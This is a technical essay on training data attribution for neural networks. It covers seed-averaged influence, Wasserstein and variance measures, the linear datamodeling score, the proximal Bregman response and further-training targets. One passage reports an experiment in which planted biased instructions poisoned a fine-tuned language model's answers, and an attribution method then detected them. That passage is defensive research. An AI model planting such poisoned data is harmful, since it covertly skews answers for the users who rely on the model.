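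The length of training is another choice. In the experiments of *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, networks trained on less data took the same number of steps as the originals, so each remaining example appeared slightly more often. With one example missing out of 1,000, the increase is only 0.1%, but the effect of removing one example also shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the two effects could be of similar size. The extra training is nearly the same whichever example is missing, so it changes the measured size of each example's effect more than the ranking of examples.

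Averaging over seeds also leaves the rest of the dataset fixed. K and Søgaard point out that, even in convex models, an example can therefore seem unimportant just because a similar one remains. Data Shapley, a method from game theory, addresses this by averaging an example's effect over subsets of the training data, but it takes far more computation than leave-one-out retraining.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over weights. They then ask how the average output on a query changes when one training example counts slightly more in the total loss. If the probability of a set of weights is proportional to exp(−total loss), the rate of change is minus the covariance between the loss on that example and the output on the query, so computing it doesn't require inverting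 a Hessian. In the local version, the distribution covers weights near one trained model, so the average describes the region around that model rather than the results of training with new seeds.

### Is the average enough?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an average alone does not make attribution reliable. They interpret the trained network as a random draw from a Bayesian posterior distribution. With T models trained on each dataset, they estimate the mean and variance of the effect τ of removing an example as

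$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big[L(q,\theta^{(t)}_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^{(t)})\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t,t'}\big[L(q,\theta^{(t)}_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^{(t')}) - \bar\tau\big]^2$$

Suppose that removing either of two examples raises the loss by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation across seeds is 0.005 for the first example and 0.5 for the second. Removing the first will almost certainly raise the loss in the next run, while removing the second is nearly as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore check attribution methods by correlating the average scores with the average effects, and the variances of the scores with the variances of the effects.

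The variance is harder to interpret than the mean because it depends on how one pairs the runs. Most of the pairs that Nguyen and colleagues compare do not share a seed, so the variance is close to 2σ² for any example, even one with no effect. If each model is compared only with its partner from the same seed, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which may be much smaller for the same example and data. The variance therefore measures how far to trust a single retraining run under a particular way of pairing the runs. It measures how much the example's effect varies from seed to seed only if one accepts same-seed pairing as the right one.

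The two sets of outputs, with and without the example, do not depend on any pairing. This is a reason to compare them directly.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* defines the influence of a training example z as the difference between the distributions of X, the output of a random run on all the data, and Y, the output of a random run without z. It proposes three measures of this difference.

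| Measure | Definition | Largest when removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | E(X) − E(Y), which is −δ_z | moves the average output |
| Change in variance | Var(Y) − Var(X) | makes the runs disagree more |
| Wasserstein distance | see below | changes the distribution in any way |

For one output per model, we can compute the Wasserstein distance by sorting the outputs in each set, matching the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. If both distributions are normal, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

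$$W_2 = \sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2}$$

Suppose that the outputs of models trained on the full data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Removing example A changes the mean to 0.3 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3. Removing example B changes the mean to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.6, which gives a distance of about 0.61. Example B therefore has the larger Wasserstein distance even though its mean shift is smaller.

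The researchers found such a case in a synthetic regression task with one input variable. At the test input, removing x₃₀ caused the largest mean shift, but removing x₃₁ caused the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing x₃₁ moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions from different seeds much more spread out, presumably because x₃₁ was one of the few points that constrained the fitted curves near the test input. Ranking points only by the average would have put x₃₁ below x₃₀ and missed how much less certain the model became without it. The researchers also found MNIST images whose removal mostly changed the variance of the output, and retraining confirmed this.

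They then checked how often the definitions disagree. They took 20 random subsets of the training data, each missing a tenth of the examples, and ranked them by each measure, using repeated retraining. The table compares these rankings with the ranking by the size of the mean shift. "Displacement" is the total number of places the subsets would have to move to turn one ranking into the other, with a maximum of 200. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the values for two unrelated rankings.

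| Compared with the mean shift | Concrete | MNIST | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance, displacement | 27.4 | 32.2 | 133 |
| Wasserstein distance, overlap of top tenth | 47% | 54% | 10% |
| Change in variance, displacement | 129.7 | 106.3 | 133 |
| Change in variance, overlap of top tenth | 8% | 11% | 10% |

The ranking by variance is almost unrelated to the ranking by mean on Concrete and only weakly related to it on MNIST. Some of this may be noise. These experiments used 50 seeds per subset, and a standard deviation estimated from 50 runs is typically off by 10%, which could change the order of subsets when the changes in variance are small. The Wasserstein ranking is much closer to the ranking by mean, but about half of the most influential subsets still differ between the two.

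When the effect is small, noise tends to inflate the Wasserstein distance, because a distance cannot be negative, whereas an estimated mean shift is as likely to be too low as too high. Two sets of 50 outputs from the same normal distribution typically differ by 0.2σ in their averages and 0.14σ in their standard deviations, which gives a distance of about 0.24σ. In the illustration with a true effect of 0.01σ, the measured distance for nearly every example would be about 25 times the effect. Researchers who measure single examples by retraining would therefore need even more care with this definition than with the average. The distance also has no sign, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the example helped or harmed.

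### Shifting each run instead of retraining

To avoid retraining, the researchers estimate the second distribution from the first. They train networks with many seeds on all the data, use unrolled differentiation to predict how each network's output would change without z, and add the predicted change to that output. The shifted outputs are an approximate sample from the distribution without z. Because the original and shifted outputs come from the same networks, most of the noise between runs cancels when they are compared.

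They tested this with 50 networks trained on UCI Concrete, after removing a random tenth of the data. The shifted outputs were closer to those of retrained networks than the original outputs were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

Unrolled differentiation tracks the whole training run and takes a lot of compute, so the researchers asked when an influence function, which needs only the finished weights, gives the same result. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the two results converge if training runs long enough, except for a component in the flat directions of the loss.

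- The gradient of the loss on z and the second derivatives of the total loss are bounded and change smoothly.
- Training uses plain gradient descent and draws each batch independently. The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/t.
- The weights and the derivative stay bounded, and the run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the derivative would probably grow without limit.
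- At the minima, the gradient of z has no component in the flat directions, and the curvature in the other directions does not come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, training with infinitely small steps would converge quickly, along paths of limited length.

The proof uses the same balance as the earlier argument about dataset size, in which the gradient of z pushes the weights and the curvature pulls them back until they settle where the influence function predicts. In a flat direction, no curvature pulls them back, so the gradient of z must go to zero. The derivative keeps the value it accumulated as the gradient shrank, which makes its component in that direction depend on the history of the run.

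The usual derivation of influence functions assumes a loss with one minimum. A deep network's loss can have many, and each run can end at a different one. The influence function at each end point gives the shift in that run from removing the example, and the shifts from many runs together describe how the distribution over runs changes. For this reason, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls influence functions "secretly distributional".

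The theorem compares two derivatives with each other, not with a network retrained without z, so it does not rule out the jumps that make fixed-seed effects unpredictable.

### When an average is easier to predict than a run

A made-up example shows why influence functions may be right on average but wrong for single runs. Suppose half of all seeds lead to a region A of weight space, where the output on the query is 0, and half lead to a region B, where it is 1. Removing z raises the output by 0.01 in both regions. Because training is chaotic, removing z also moves one seed in five to the other region, equally often in each direction.

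The same-seed difference is 0.01 for four seeds out of five and about 1 or −1 for the rest. An influence function predicts 0.01 for every seed, which is badly wrong for a fifth of them. But the deviations from 0.01 cancel on average, so the expected effect is exactly 0.01.

Averaging over seeds works only if the jumps cancel. Suppose that removing z raises the share of runs that end in B from 50% to 51%, and the average output rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The influence function predicts only half of this rise, because it accounts for changes within each region but not for changes in how often training reaches each one.

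A second theorem in the paper makes the same condition explicit. It assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights become exponentially less likely as their loss rises, and that this distribution concentrates on the global minima of the loss. It also assumes that the loss on z is the same at every global minimum. Otherwise, removing z would make some minima more likely than others, as in the 51% case. Under these assumptions, the influence function gives the small, smooth shift of the weights that brings their distribution closest to the one without z in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

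We do not know how often this condition holds in deep networks. In the researchers' tests on small networks, every method except unrolled differentiation fell short of predicting the changes in variance, so influence functions are better supported as estimates of the average than of the variance.

### Pruning with one seed or ten

To test whether averaging is useful in practice, the researchers removed harmful training images. They first trained 10 Swin transformers, each with a different seed, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A Swin transformer is an image model that compares patches of a picture within small windows. For each model, they used an influence function with an approximate Hessian to estimate how removing each image would change the loss on a validation set. They then used two methods to choose which images to remove.

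1. With fixed-seed scores, each model had its own list of the 5,000 images whose removal should reduce that model's validation loss the most. They retrained with the same seed as before, without those images.
2. With averaged scores, they made a single list of the 5,000 images whose removal should reduce the validation loss the most on average over the 10 models. They retrained with all 10 seeds without those images.

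Both lists improved average test accuracy and average validation loss compared with training on all the images, which is a harder baseline than removing 5,000 images at random. The list from averaged scores gave the larger improvement on both measures.

If the influence functions had predicted each seed's effects perfectly, 10 separate lists should have done at least as well as one shared list. The researchers conclude that influence functions estimate the distribution more accurately than they estimate a single seed. The result supports the claim that the scores predict fixed-seed effects poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they estimate the average accurately. Averaging 10 noisy scores reduces their noise whatever they estimate, and a list chosen from one model is more likely to include images by chance. The reasoning also assumes that the effects of individual images add up, which may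 not hold for 5,000 images, a tenth of the dataset.

Retraining with seed 2 using the list made for seed 1 would help to separate these explanations. If the accuracy were as high as with seed 2's own list, the scores would contain no useful information about the particular seed, leaving noise reduction as the only explanation. Either way, averaging the scores over seeds is worthwhile for a developer choosing data for new models, if there is enough compute for the extra training runs.

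### Influence as a statistical test

Averaging also hides whether removing an example changes every run a little or a few runs a lot. *f-INE* describes two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effects are equal. Someone who will retrain only once is sure to gain by removing the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best would do better to remove the second.

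The researchers instead define influence through a test that, as in membership inference, uses a model's output to decide whether the example was in its training data. Let α be the probability of deciding that the example was missing when it was present, and β the probability of the opposite mistake. Each α has a lowest possible β, and these pairs form a curve. An example has a large influence if α and β can both be small.

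Two curves can cross, as they do for the two harmful examples, so curves do not always give a ranking. The researchers therefore use a single number μ, which describes two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. If the best test with α = 5% has β = 20%, then μ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. When the outputs with and without the example are normal with the same spread, the size of μ is the expected effect divided by the standard deviation between runs. In the illustration with an effect of 0.01σ, μ is 0.01, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would identify 5.1% of the models that lack the example.

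They justify the single number with a result from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. Training consists of many small steps, and the combined evidence from many similar steps approaches the normal case, much as sums of random numbers do. If each of k steps has influence μ, the whole run has at most μ√k. This result assumes an observer who sees every step. If the observer sees only the final model, the result gives only an upper limit, and the curve may have a different shape.

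Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example, so the algorithm uses the steps of one run.

1. At regular points during training, take a random batch that includes the example and compute the dot product of its average gradient with the query's gradient.
2. Do the same for a random batch without the example.
3. Train a second model from different initial weights, and subtract its dot products to remove trends that both models share.
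4. Compare the two lists of results at every possible threshold, compute μ at each, and keep the value that is largest in size.

The definition is about variation between seeds, but this sample comes mostly from different points in one run. An example that matters early in training but not later would produce a wide spread even if every seed gave the same result. Choosing the largest μ over all thresholds also makes scores too large when the lists are short.

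The method was good at finding planted examples. The researchers changed 20% of the labels in MNIST and ranked each image by its influence on itself. This ranking did about as well as TracIn's, and on average did 13.85% better than TRAK's and 3.83% better than that of influence functions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on instructions that included 50 biased ones they had added about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. On ten two-choice questions per topic, negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. For Biden, the method placed more than 60% of the planted instructions in the highest-scoring fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities, and the 20% expected from a random ranking.

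One planted story described Biden's childhood with only a subtle hint of criticism. LESS missed it because the average similarity was almost the same with and without it. The new score put it in the top tenth because the similarity was unusually high at a few checkpoints.

Across three training runs, the scores varied 64% less than those of LESS, relative to the size of the average score. That comparison may favor the new method, because dividing by the average makes scores near zero look unstable. LESS produces many such scores, while taking the largest μ pushes scores away from zero. These tests also measure whether a method can find examples that belong to a planted group, not whether μ for a single example matches what retraining would show.

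### Using an average for one model

The main objection to averaging over seeds is that people usually ask about a model they already have. The average describes the training procedure rather than the particular model they are using.

Nguyen and colleagues consider a compromise, which is to keep the existing model fixed and treat only the model without the example as random. They point out that retraining is still ambiguous in that case, since many models could result from the smaller dataset. Averaging over them gives

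$$F(D\setminus z) - f(D, s) = \delta_z - \varepsilon(D, s)$$

The last term is the existing model's seed noise, which is the same for every removed example. The compromise therefore ranks the examples correctly but gives misleading effect sizes, as does any method that shares one full-data run.

There is good reason to prefer fixed-seed methods such as MAGIC where training is smooth enough for them to work, because we can average their predictions over seeds to estimate the expected effect, but we can't recover the effect for a particular seed from the average. Where training is not smooth enough, the expected effect may be the only quantity we can predict.

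How well the average predicts the effect on one model depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. If the same-seed differences are normally distributed, the effect on a particular model has the same sign as the expected effect with the following probability.

| Expected effect | Paired runs unrelated (ρ = 0) | Paired runs similar (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| 0.2σ | 56% | 67% |
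| 1σ | 76% | 99% |

Even if we know the average effect over seeds exactly, it is almost useless as a guide to any one model when it is only 0.01σ. It is a good guide when it is as large as the noise and the paired runs are similar.

Averages can also put limits on what happened in one model when the output either occurs or doesn't. Suppose a share p of models trained on all the data reproduce a certain text, and a share q of models trained without one document do. At most a share q of all seeds can lead to the text both with and without the document. So at least (p − q)/p of the models that reproduce the text would not have done so without the document, however one pairs the runs. If p is 95% and q is 5%, that is about 95% of them, and the author of the document has strong evidence about any such model. If p is 62% and q is 61%, the true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to about 63%, because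 the averages don't show how many runs switched in each direction.

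## What do group removal and further training measure instead?

Measuring the average effect of removing one example can take hundreds of thousands of training runs, so researchers usually measure something else. Some remove many examples at once, which makes the change large enough to detect despite the noise between runs, but this gives the effect of the group rather than of any one example. Others start from the finished model and train it a little further without the example. This keeps the noise small, but it doesn't measure the effect of leaving the example out from the start.

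### What "retrain without the example" leaves open

Cost is only one reason to look for a substitute. In their 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation, Bae and colleagues point out that the usual leave-one-out formula assumes a training loss with a single lowest point, which training reaches exactly. Deep networks rarely meet these conditions, so an experimenter who wants to "retrain without the example" has several things to decide:

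- The starting point can be new initial weights or the finished network's weights.
- The length of training matters if the network had not converged, because extra steps then change it even if the experimenter removes nothing.
- Initial weights and batch order can be fixed or averaged over.
- The learning rate, number of epochs and other hyperparameters also affect the answer, so it holds only for those settings.

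Bae and colleagues regard the expected leave-one-out effect as the more standardised version, but they still evaluated attribution methods by removing groups.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, tried to predict a network's output on a test image from only the list of training examples it had seen. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which takes just over a week on eight graphics processors, and recorded each network's margin on every test image. For each test image they fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, which has one weight per training image and predicts the margin for a subset by adding up the weights of the images in it. They included a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because a test image probably depends on only a few training images.

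To check the predictions, they trained 100 networks on each new subset and averaged the margins, which removes most of the seed noise. The predicted and averaged margins had a correlation above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so it is high partly because some images have a large margin whatever the subset. But the relationship was also strong for each of the three test images they plotted separately, which suggests that the effects of training images are nearly additive when the subsets are random.

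Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this design into a test for any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each with half of the examples.
2. Train five networks with different seeds on each subset.
3. For each query and subset, average the output of the five networks.
4. Add up the scores that the attribution method gives to the examples in the subset. This is the method's prediction.
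5. Compute the rank correlation between the averages and the predictions over the 100 subsets, then average it over 2,000 queries.

For one query, with τ(z) for the score of example z and f̄(S_j) for the average output of the networks trained on subset S_j, this is

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \operatorname{rankcorr}\Big(\big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z)\big\}\Big)$$

The test uses the same 500 networks for every query and method. Park and colleagues found that TRAK scored about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, while influence functions and gradient similarity scored much lower. TRAK had an advantage because its last step chooses a threshold that maximises the LDS on the networks it uses.

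### Why groups are easier to see

Let s be the spread of the expected effects, meaning their standard deviation over the n training examples. If effects add up, removing a random group of k examples changes the average output by the sum of k of them. The standard deviation of this sum over random groups is about

$$s\sqrt{k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)}$$

For small groups the factor 1 − k/n is close to 1, so the spread grows with the square root of k. For large groups the factor reduces the spread, because the groups overlap so much that their sums differ less. The noise between runs, σ, should stay about the same however many examples are removed.

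The earlier illustration used s = 0.001 and σ = 0.1. The table applies the formula to a dataset of 50,000 examples and gives the highest correlation a perfect method can reach, given the noise.

| Examples removed | Spread of the true group effects | Ceiling, one run per group | Ceiling, five runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
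| 5,000 | 0.067 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 25,000 | 0.112 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

When half the data is removed, the true differences between groups are slightly larger than the noise, even though the effect of removing any single example is only a hundredth of the noise. The same formula explains why every method's LDS fell sharply when Bae and colleagues removed only one example per subset.

In Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 implies that the effects of single examples had a spread of about 0.005σ, if the subsets held half of the images. Detecting an effect of that size with independent seeds would take about 670,000 runs with the example and as many without it. The effect is probably smaller in a network trained on all 50,000 images.

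### What a high LDS leaves uncertain

If effects are additive and there is no noise, the correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between scores and true effects over single examples, because moving from examples to groups multiplies the covariance and both variances by the same factor. The LDS is therefore an efficient test of single-example scores as a whole, but it can be high even when many of those scores are wrong.

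Suppose that 50 of 50,000 training images have effects of 0.05 on a query, half of them positive and half negative, and the rest have effects of 0.0005, also evenly split. If a method scores the 50 images correctly and gives every other image a zero, its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, although it is wrong about 99.9% of the images. *Datamodels* found that real attribution scores are often concentrated in this way. Similarly, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) concludes from theory, for models with fewer weights than training examples, that TRAK's replacement of the network with a linear model causes substantial errors but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones.

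The LDS also does not depend on the average score. All the subsets have the same size, so adding 0.01 to the score of every example raises every prediction equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, even though it could make thousands of harmful examples look helpful. Multiplying all scores by a thousand also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a method can have a high LDS and be wrong about the size of every effect.

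The effect being measured depends on the size of the subsets. Suppose two training images are identical, and either one is enough to raise the query's margin by 1. If each subset contains a share α of the data, adding one copy matters only when the other is absent, so its average effect is 1 − α. This is 0.9 when subsets hold a tenth of the data, 0.5 when they hold half, and almost zero when they leave out only one example. A method that correctly gives each copy a score of 0.5 for half-size subsets would therefore be wrong about the effect of removing one copy from the full dataset, which is zero.

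Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at other subset sizes still predicted the effects of removing groups, but each size was better for some kinds of removal and worse for others. The choice of size may matter less for comparing attribution methods, since Bae and colleagues report that the ranking of methods typically stayed the same across subset sizes.

The number of seeds per subset also affects the score. Bae and colleagues used between 5 and 100, depending on the task, and found that the LDS rose with more seeds. With the CIFAR-10 noise that Vary and colleagues measured, the ceiling on the score is about 0.77 for five seeds and 0.92 for twenty. The same method could score 0.40 in a paper that uses five seeds and 0.48 in one that uses twenty, so scores are comparable only if the papers use the same number of seeds or correct for the noise.

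Recent benchmarks differ on these choices. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), Wang, Deng and colleagues call the LDS one of the most widely used metrics. Their definition has one model per subset, and they computed the LDS from 50 retrained models for each of three standard set-ups (a small network on MNIST, a 9-layer ResNet on two classes of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2). MAGIC's 2025 tests removed 1% of the data and used a fixed seed. Vary and colleagues (2026) used two seeds per subset with a noise correction.

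A method's LDS also depends on its settings. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, raising the damping of one version of the influence function from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its LDS, and the best settings differed between set-ups. A low LDS may therefore result from poor tuning.

### Removing the examples that matter most

An experimenter can remove the examples that a method ranks highest for one query instead of a random group. Their effects have the same sign, so the total effect grows in proportion to the size of the group, rather than to its square root as it does for random groups. In the illustration, 100 images that each raise the margin by 0.001 together raise it by 0.1, as much as the noise between runs. The effects of 100 random images would typically add up to 0.01.

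Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to look for the smallest group of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a test image on average. For about half of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images they tried, the group had 250 images or fewer, and for a fifth it had fewer than 40. They retrained without the groups and confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images. Because the networks misclassify the image on average over several runs, this is evidence about the group's expected effect.

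The removal test can favour a different method from the LDS. For each of 100 test images, Bae and colleagues removed the highest-ranked training images, retrained with three seeds and counted how many of the test images the networks got wrong. Their method, SOURCE, approximates unrolled differentiation with a few checkpoints. It did best in this test, although it did not have the highest LDS on CIFAR-10. The LDS is based on ranking random subsets, so it depends on the scores of all the examples, while the removal test depends only on the top of the list.

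Neither kind of group removal measures the effect of a single example. If removing 40 images together changes a prediction, each image may account for a fortieth of the change, or five of them may account for nearly all of it. Removing any one image may also have no effect while the other 39 remain in the training set.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The alternative to removing groups is to stay close to the trained weights. Bae and colleagues asked in their 2022 paper which quantity influence functions actually estimate in a deep network. Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the weights that minimise

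$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Br}_i(\theta)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ̂ are the finished network's weights and λ is the damping. The term Br_i is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the finished network's output. If ŷ is the old output, y the new one and L_i the loss on example i as a function of the output, it is

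$$\mathrm{Br}_i = L_i(y) - L_i(\hat y) - \nabla L_i(\hat y)^{\top}(y-\hat y)$$

For a squared-error loss, this term is the squared difference between the new and old outputs, so it does not depend on the label. Minimising the whole expression keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to the original ones, increases the loss on z, and keeps the weights from moving far. The network starts at the minimum of every term except the one for z, so only the removal of z changes it, even if training stopped early.

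In the chair example, the PBRF without damping gives exactly the line that least squares fits without the 3 kg chair. The original line already has the smallest total error, so staying close to its predictions has the same effect as fitting the other data. The two targets differ only when the assumptions behind the influence function fail.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts of the gap between retraining and influence estimates by adding one change at a time and recording how much the network's outputs moved.

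| Part of the gap | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training starts from the finished weights instead of the initial ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping penalises distance from the finished weights |
| Non-convergence gap | The finished network's own predictions replace the training labels as the target |
| Linearisation error | Straight-line and quadratic approximations replace the network and its loss |
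| Solver error | An iterative procedure solves the resulting equations only approximately |

The PBRF includes the first three changes, so influence functions differ from it only by the last two, which are usually small. For a small language model whose training was stopped after ten epochs to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the first three.

They also removed randomly chosen training examples from a tenth of MNIST, one at a time, and compared the change in test loss predicted by the influence function with three measured changes. The table gives the rank correlations.

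| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The paper describes 20 removals per network. Correlations between unrelated lists of that length have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so all five values for retraining from the initial weights are consistent with pure noise. They do not show how well influence functions estimate the expected leave-one-out effect. The high correlations in the last column show that the PBRF is a target that can be measured with little noise from seeds.

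They are weaker evidence that the PBRF is a useful target, because it was built to match the influence function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes this link explicit.

A common version of the influence function replaces the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own curvature and so has no directions of negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* describes this version as the exact rate at which the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) changes as one example loses weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same target for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the poor results of the original formula.

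The PBRF describes how a model would change if it kept its other predictions but fitted one example less well. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. When they removed a larger share of the data, however, the linearisation error rose sharply. Removing a group therefore makes an effect easier to see above the noise but makes the influence function less accurate.

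### Training the finished model further

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, start from a practical problem. Someone who downloads a model often has the final weights but no checkpoints and no way to repeat the training. They propose to continue ordinary training from those weights, once with all the data and once without example z. If g(D, ξ) is the output on the query after further training on data D in the random order ξ, the target is

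$$a_z = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,g(D\setminus z,\xi) - g(D,\xi)\,\big]$$

The second term corrects for the effect of further training alone. Suppose the query's loss is 0.50 in the finished model, 0.44 after five more epochs on all the data and 0.45 after five more epochs without z. Removing z then raises the loss by 0.01, the difference between 0.45 and 0.44. Comparing 0.45 with 0.50 would wrongly suggest that removing z lowers the loss.

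Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random data orders. They subtracted z's loss, divided by n, from the loss of every batch instead of deleting z, so that the result depends less on which batch z falls into. They removed 100 training examples, one at a time, for each of four tabular datasets, and 50 each for CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a BERT model classifies as positive or negative. With 100 orders per removal, each tabular dataset required 10,000 further training runs.

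Subtracting the full-data result left a bias on some datasets that varied from epoch to epoch. The main results therefore use the average output over all the runs with one example missing as the baseline instead. This removes the bias, but a score of zero now means that an example has the same effect as the average removed example, and no longer shows whether removing the example changes anything.

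They then compared these measured effects with the scores of eight gradient-based methods. The dot product of the gradients of z and the query matched well at first, but less well as further training went on. We would expect this, because after a single small step on all the data, the difference between the two runs is proportional to the gradient of z, and its effect on the query is proportional to the dot product. Over more steps, curvature starts to matter. Influence functions that use curvature more fully matched for longer, but never as well as the dot product did at its best. All the methods matched much less well on CIFAR-10 and SST-2.

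Averaging over more data orders increased agreement on every dataset, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20. A single run is therefore a noisy measurement even near the trained weights, but retraining from scratch would need far more than 20 runs.

Wei and colleagues prefer this target to the PBRF because it uses the ordinary training loss, whereas the PBRF's objective is tailored to influence functions. The drawback is that the result depends on how long the further training lasts, and they leave open how long that should be.

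### Effects from early in training

Wei and colleagues distinguish an example's *contribution* during training from the finished model's *sensitivity* to it. Further training measures sensitivity. It compares two runs that start from weights the example has already helped to shape, so the example's earlier effects are present in both and cancel. For instance, if the example sent training towards one region of low loss instead of another in the first few hundred steps, both runs begin in that region.

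For the mislabelled photograph of a bird, further training and leave-one-out retraining can give very different results. A network that has memorised the label "truck" has almost no loss on the photograph, and so almost no gradient from it. A few more epochs without the photograph may leave the prediction unchanged, because few other images produce gradients that would change it. Brief further training could therefore miss one of the clearest leave-one-out effects.

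Training in stages causes a similar problem. Bae and colleagues trained a network for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and asked how the first-stage images affected the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the researchers had to pool the data and treat the final weights as the best ones for both. SOURCE handles each stage separately and had a higher LDS than influence functions.

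In SOURCE's formula, a later stage of K steps with learning rate η multiplies what an earlier example left behind, in a direction of curvature h, by

$$e^{-\eta K h}$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and K = 1,000 later steps, less than 1% of an example's effect remains in directions where the curvature h is 0.05, and about 90% remains where h is 0.001. The effects of early examples therefore survive mainly in the flatter directions. Computing how much survives requires the learning rates and some checkpoints from training, because the final weights do not record when an example appeared.
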